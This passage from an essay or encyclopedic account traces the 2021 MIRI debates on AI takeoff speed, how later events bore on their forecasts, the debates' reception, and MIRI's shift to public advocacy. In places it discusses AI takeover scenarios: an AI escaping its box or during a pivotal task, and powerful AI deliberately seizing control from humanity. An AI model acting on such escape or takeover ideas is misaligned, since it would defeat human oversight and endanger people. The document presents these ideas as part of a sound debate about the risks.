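Yudkowsky thought AGI would just happen one day, like the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk in 1903, when nothing like their airplane had flown before. He doubted that anyone could have predicted the flight by studying the earlier travel industry, however neatly historians fit it into a story afterward.

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky made the most progress with this example when Cotra explained how Christiano saw it. The first airplane was a poor prototype that hardly affected travel, and airliners came only after decades of investment. She said Christiano thought AI's equivalent of the first flight at Kitty Hawk had already happened. It was something like AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard way to recognize images, and AI was now in the period of heavy investment that follows. Yudkowsky thought AI's equivalent of that flight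 was still to come.

Both accounts of the history of aviation are true, so that history cannot settle the disagreement. Bensinger added that the quality of a first prototype depends on the physics of the technology, so he did not see why people should expect to learn much about AGI from a survey of bridges and steamships. Carl Shulman replied that, across thousands of past technologies, one idea has rarely produced a huge jump without worse predecessors. He already expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI helped to improve AI, and he said that supposing an unprecedented algorithm would turn up at that same moment added a "separate, additional miracle".

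Shulman's argument is the best one for a soft takeoff because it doesn't depend on governments or economic statistics. It shows that a giant leap in algorithms is unlikely, but AI might still cross Yudkowsky's threshold through ordinary progress.

### EfficientZero

On November 3, Yudkowsky said that a new result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of present-day AI. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play per game. According to the explainer *EfficientZero*, it reached 116% of the median human score on a standard set of games, compared with about 41% for the best earlier program. EfficientZero improved on DeepMind's MuZero, which Yudkowsky saw as the leading approach to AGI.

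Rohin Shah pointed out that the scores had less than tripled. Yudkowsky replied that the right measure was how much more play the earlier program would need to catch up. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen estimated that it would need about four times as much. Christiano and Yudkowsky then argued about whether a factor of four was surprising. Christiano guessed that the field had improved by factors of four, two and four in three successive years. MuZero's designers had not been aiming for good results from so little play, and a smaller academic group had held the record. DeepMind had also obtained a similar result that year but had not published it.

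Karnofsky asked why the argument had not stopped once the estimated improvement came down to a factor of four, and Yudkowsky admitted that it should have. He had first thought the improvement was ten- to a hundredfold, and he agreed that fourfold over two years was the normal pace of software progress. On November 26 he told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", giving him some credit for having assigned a higher probability to what happened. Both considered it a small update. It is still a reason to be careful with examples of sudden progress, since a result can look sudden until somebody compares it with the right earlier program.

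### Biological anchors

Cotra had published a long forecast of AI timelines in 2020, using a method called biological anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, using biological comparisons that ranged from the computation one human brain does while growing up to the computation evolution used to produce brains. She then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, to estimate when somebody could afford the training. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

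Yudkowsky attacked the method in his fictional dialogue. He thought brains and computers use computation too differently to infer the needs of one from the other, and that unknown new algorithms could greatly reduce the computation required. He also had earlier attempts in mind, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had been right about the computers and wrong about AI. Cotra replied that Moravec had meant AI would arrive with the $1,000 computers, in which case his forecast still looked reasonable in 2021.

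Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for an attempt to pinpoint a date. He argued that if developers could build powerful AI with roughly known methods and an enormous amount of computation, the year they can afford that computation is a soft upper bound. On this view, powerful AI will probably arrive by then, and a better algorithm would only bring it sooner. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply in the dialogue, where he called the estimate nearly uninformative and separately said he thought its dates were too late.

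Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that a forecast centered on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", although it credits Cotra with foreseeing how far larger networks and more computation would take AI. Karnofsky's reading of the forecast as an upper bound has held so far, since AI could arrive earlier without contradicting it, but a bound that may be decades too late is little help in deciding how urgently to prepare.

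### The Olympiad bet

Christiano resented being told that people who thought like him were always caught by surprise, and he offered to bet on almost anything. He and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a subject because Yudkowsky expected most trends to continue until shortly before the world ended, and he could win a bet on economic growth only when it did. In November 2021 they found a question that would be settled by 2025, which was whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high school students.

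Christiano's final estimate was an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a less than 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of that year's six problems, which was just enough for gold.

The usual way to score such forecasts is to divide one person's probability for what happened by the other's. If Yudkowsky's figure is taken as exactly 16%, the ratio is 16 to 8, or 2, so he gains one bit (the base-2 logarithm of 2). Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained about 0.13 bits, from a ratio of 92 to 84. Christiano first wrote that if he lost, anyone who had trusted both men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. He withdrew this as advice when a reader objected that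 neither man had studied the question much.

The wording leaves room for dispute. The forecasts concerned an AI built before the contest and following the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal that required a publicly released program and machine-checkable proofs. The winning models were unreleased and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Some readers thought Yudkowsky had won, while another thought the result fell just short. Neither man appears to have formally settled the bet, but Yudkowsky was clearly right that AI could do the mathematics in time.

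His win is weak evidence about takeoff speed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was exceptionally hard and neither model solved it. Christiano had warned that over four contests, an AI might win gold through a lucky set of easy problems. Progress had also come in steps, since Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024. AI won gold sooner than Christiano expected, but progress can be faster than expected and still be smooth.

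### The other forecasts in 2026

Yudkowsky suspected that enlarging existing networks would not be enough to reach AGI. "I don't see us getting to AGI on Stack More Layers," he wrote. Christiano thought more layers would be enough, perhaps with a change in what developers train the network to do. So far Christiano looks closer to right. The leading models whose designs are public are still based on transformers. Many of them send each piece of text through only part of the network, a technique Yudkowsky had been inclined to call a small change. The biggest advance since then has been training that rewards models for reasoning their way to correct answers. Yudkowsky could reasonably count this as one of the insights he thought were missing, and he could also say that AGI has not arrived yet.

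Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI to improve at programming, but Christiano made a more specific revenue forecast. He guessed that revenue from OpenAI's programming model Codex would start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would make about $80 million after three doublings. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its programming tool, Claude Code, had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion within six months of its general release. Christiano also expected the chipmaker Nvidia to lose its high profit margins and fall behind other companies that benefit from AI, but it became the most valuable company in the world. Christiano's errors don't count in Yudkowsky's favor, because Yudkowsky had made no opposing forecast on either point.

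The Riemann hypothesis is a better test, because Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed it as a possible sign of which of them was right. In September 2021 Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40% if the end came within about five years and 65% if it took longer. Mathematicians used AI to prove it in November 2026, when world output was still growing by roughly 3% a year. This favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.2 to 2, although their forecasts were for slightly different events. Christiano said the day after giving his forecast that an early proof would not surprise him much, and Yudkowsky had worried that the problem might suit existing methods unusually well.

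Investment has gone more as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky said that spending more than $50 billion on a single AGI project would start to resemble the world Christiano described, and that spending $10 trillion would resemble it much more. Large technology companies together now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centers. That is well short of $10 trillion, but the AI industry is already far more crowded than the one in which Yudkowsky thought AGI might emerge unnoticed.

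The most relevant evidence is about AI doing AI research. Christiano predicted that AI would be mediocre at it, but still very valuable, for years before it became great. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre stage might last a month, or even an hour. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but it is still weak at inventing new methods. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to find a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

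This looks like the mediocre stage, and it has already lasted longer than a month. Yudkowsky could answer that these systems are still below his threshold, at 0.999 rather than 1.001. Nobody knows how to measure how close they are. Christiano's own test is also far from being met. Even if growth jumped to 19% at the start of 2027, world output would not double until the end of 2030.

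## How the conversations were received and what MIRI did next

MIRI posted the first log on November 15, 2021, on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The log takes more than an hour and a half to read, but it drew about 150 comments. A moderator curated it, which means the site recommended it to all its readers. The moderator praised the attempt to bridge the large gaps between the speakers' assumptions and hoped for more such dialogues between researchers.

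### Readers on LessWrong and elsewhere

Some commenters were less happy with how Yudkowsky argued. One thought he was "basically right but doing a poor job of arguing for the position". Another understood why somebody would eventually run a dangerous planner carelessly, but not why nobody could run one safely, and asked other readers to rephrase the argument. They gave different arguments, evidently because Yudkowsky had left a step for them to fill in. One said that any wish ambitious enough to count as a pivotal act involves too many details of human values for anyone to state it correctly. Another worried that the plan might be a trap, or that the AI might escape while still working on it.

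Commenters sometimes took the discussion further than the log did. One reader asked why alignment should be harder to learn than competence, when people pick up values as easily as facts. Someone replied that almost any complicated long-term reward teaches an AI to be competent, but very few teach it to be aligned. The reader moved toward that view after thinking of people who abandon their society's values once they become powerful.

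Another commenter offered an argument for Ngo's side. Yudkowsky thought that people could do useful work on alignment but could not carry out a pivotal act themselves. The commenter inferred that there should be some level of ability at which an AI is better than people at alignment research but still too weak for a pivotal act. The commenter did not know whether AI would pass through that level too quickly for anyone to use it.

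LessWrong users vote on each year's best posts about a year later. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 238 people voted, and the first log came tenth among the 149 posts with at least one review. It won a $600 silver prize, although *Prizes for the 2021 Review* calls it "fairly hard to read" and lacking in easily digestible takeaways. An organizer wrote in *The 2021 Review Phase* that the dialogues had produced important progress "in a diffuse way". The same organizer struggled to extract the points from Yudkowsky's essay on biological anchors, and paid another user $100 for a review that spelled some of them out.

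Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had helped prepare the logs, wrote the most personal review, reproduced in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*. He called the first log perhaps the best of the series and agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments, but found them "kind of closed off". He meant that the alignment field has trouble acting on them, because many people's jobs and funding depend on the arguments being false, and those who accept the arguments no longer share a plan to organize around.

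Habryka regretted having spent two years building a community that he now thought was too optimistic and mostly made things worse. He considered this one of the biggest mistakes of his life, and thought that engaging more closely with the dialogues would have prevented it. He wanted a sequel in which Yudkowsky and Soares argued with each other about what to do next. His point about jobs and funding explains why a field might ignore these arguments, but it isn't evidence that the arguments are correct. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky had been "quite wrong", since GPT was fairly intelligent without being an agent, but still feared that economic pressure would lead people to hand control to agents.

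A reviewer of the log with Jaan Tallinn noticed that Tallinn often asked a question, got a long answer, and then had to explain that he had asked something else. The reviewer thought the discussion had hardly advanced since Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson.

Bill Benzon, who doubted that AI with human-level intelligence would ever arrive, had read only "bits and pieces" of the series by March 2022. He evidently found the transcripts less useful than a list of points on which the field disagrees, which Bensinger had compiled during the closing question session. Benzon saved the list on his blog, New Savanna. It includes whether AGI is just a larger GPT-3, whether a smaller disaster will come first as a warning, and whether governments will play any part.

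### The summaries

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, brought the arguments to a much wider audience in three essays. *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022) appeared on January 18 and covered Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo. The essays on Cotra and Christiano followed on February 23 and April 4. The first essay presents the debate largely as a choice between "tool" AI, which only answers questions, and "agent" AI, which pursues goals. This is easier to follow than Ngo's spectrum of agency, but it obscures his suggestion that a system could be somewhat agentic and still safe enough to use.

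Readers at Astral Codex Ten then argued about whether people could keep a dangerous AI in a box. One proposed welding the box shut and posting guards with orders to shoot anyone who seemed likely to open it. Another replied that people would build such an AI to cure cancer or become billionaires, and would have to follow its instructions to do either. Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Ngo with the example of someone retyping an AI's DNA sequences into an email.

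In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander illustrated how steady progress can have sudden effects. He imagined an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes, although the rate of progress is the same.

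He also quantified the chimpanzee argument. The step from chimpanzees to humans took about 7 million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, or 1.4%. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, which would leave little time for a soft takeoff. Alexander called the comparison forced, and wrote that Christiano had convinced him not to rely too heavily on the chimpanzee argument.

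Alexander admitted that he was presenting a scattered debate "as if it all happened at once". He had also thought Christiano was more confident in a gradual takeoff, until Christiano told him that he saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast one. Alexander guessed that recursive self-improvement was where Yudkowsky "most wants to take the discussion", though Yudkowsky had asked readers not to make that kind of guess.

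Shah checked his summary of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky with the people involved and revised it after comments in the channel. He published it in his Alignment Newsletter in January 2022. Shah (2022) reduced Yudkowsky's side to a few numbered steps. He called world-changing plans "consequentialist" because of the simplest way to produce them, which he thought Yudkowsky expected people to find first. This wording puts the danger in the process that finds the plan rather than in the plan itself.

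Later in 2022, an entrant in a UC Berkeley competition for explaining alignment research wrote up the log on technology forecasting. The entrant sorted its examples into past technologies, startups and individual talent, and compared Christiano's expectation of gradual progress with a study by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. They had found 10 large, well-supported jumps across 38 technological trends. They counted a jump as large if it equaled at least a century of earlier progress.

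Grace's team had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so that figure is not the rate at which technologies in general jump. A reader of the original log had tried to estimate that rate and got 24%. Shah replied that for AI the starting estimate should be much lower, perhaps 5%. The write-up makes the historical question much clearer than the log does, but it can't show whether AI resembles the technologies in the sample. Its author concluded that the speakers had often talked past each other.

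### Who changed their mind?

While the conversations were still going on, Ngo reported that he had shifted about 15% toward Yudkowsky's view, the clearest change by a participant. Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagreed substantially the following summer.

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of his reasons for expecting AGI to cause a catastrophe and for thinking that alignment researchers, including those at MIRI, were failing to prevent one. He wrote that he would accept an AGI that completed a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought that researchers were not on course to achieve even that. The list is easier to use than the logs because readers can dispute it point by point.

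Christiano did so two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI might well take control from humanity deliberately and permanently. He accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but objected that Yudkowsky confuses this with being unable to learn anything from earlier failures. He also thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided, since aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risks. Ngo had proposed similar uses for AI the previous September, so the logs and the list had clarified the disagreement but not resolved it.

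By 2022 Cotra expected transformative AI around 2040, about a decade earlier than in her original report. This brought her closer to Yudkowsky's view that her dates were too late, though not necessarily to his reasons. When Alexander returned to her forecast on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, he traced its error mainly to her assumption that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year. The actual figure was about 200%. Together with more spending and cheaper chips, this meant that the effective computation available for training grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in her model. A later version of the model gives a date of 2030 with the corrected figures.

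Yudkowsky had attacked Cotra's whole method, but it has held up better than he expected. Alexander still gave Yudkowsky credit for a simpler argument that AGI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeded early or because people found something better.

### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI had mostly tried to reach technical people, including with the logs. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, a change that its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in a strategy update at the start of 2024. MIRI's main goal was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood it far better. If governments would not agree to that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

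Bourgon gave two main reasons. The first was that MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Most of its researchers gave AGI forecasts in a fall 2023 poll, and the median was nine years. The second was that the public had reacted better than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky had given a frank interview to the cryptocurrency show *Bankless* in February 2023, and in March he published an article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a Senate forum that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

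In September 2021, by contrast, Yudkowsky had thought that stirring up public fear would lose goodwill, gain a delay with no clear use and perhaps start a race between governments. The friendly reception in 2023 is fairly good evidence against the worry about goodwill. By then MIRI also had a use for the delay. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should stop trying to solve alignment with their present abilities and first find ways to make humans smarter, perhaps by copying minds into computers.

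MIRI had a much weaker answer to the worry about a race. Bourgon acknowledged that an agreement would obviously be hard to reach and enforce. He wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

He also thought that MIRI's write-ups from 2021 and 2022 had helped convey its view of the situation. But the successes he described when explaining the change of strategy were the interview and the TIME article, so the events of 2023 probably influenced the new strategy more than the logs did. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the change, arguing in a note to the update that research was MIRI's greater advantage over the medium and long term. She expected technical arguments aimed at regulators and the leaders of AI companies to achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

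Some alignment researchers felt neglected, even though the 2021 conversations had been an attempt to communicate with the rest of the alignment community. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Seth Herd wrote in 2024 that he wished MIRI would put more effort into this communication, and offered to do some of it himself.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares presented their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue that the major AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than people at everything, and that success would end life on Earth.

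The book drops some of the language that had put people off. *JDP Reviews IABIED* notes that the word "paperclip" never appears in it. Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue that an AI would develop its own favorite things and want to fill the world with them, and that these would probably not include humans as they are now. jdp, who had blamed Yudkowsky's earlier rhetoric for setting back alignment research, considered this a substantial improvement.

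Other critics objected to the substance. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier disagreed with people who recommended the book simply because it drew attention to the danger. She argued that different accounts of how AI might take over call for different research and policies, so the details matter, especially when the book proposes "draconian" monitoring of computer chips. Her objection resembles Ngo's in 2021, when he accepted much of the danger but doubted that Yudkowsky's theory could support such specific conclusions.

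In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) chose to criticize the book because they could find no standard statement of the case for AI risk. They published their reply on the website of Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they had their own reasons to answer the book. Their title calls the case unfalsifiable, a criticism close to the one behind Ngo's request for successful advance predictions.

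During its fundraiser at the end of 2025, MIRI told potential donors it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before. Its past work would be a poor guide to these, so it suggested they look at the book and the publicity around it to judge MIRI's ability to change direction.
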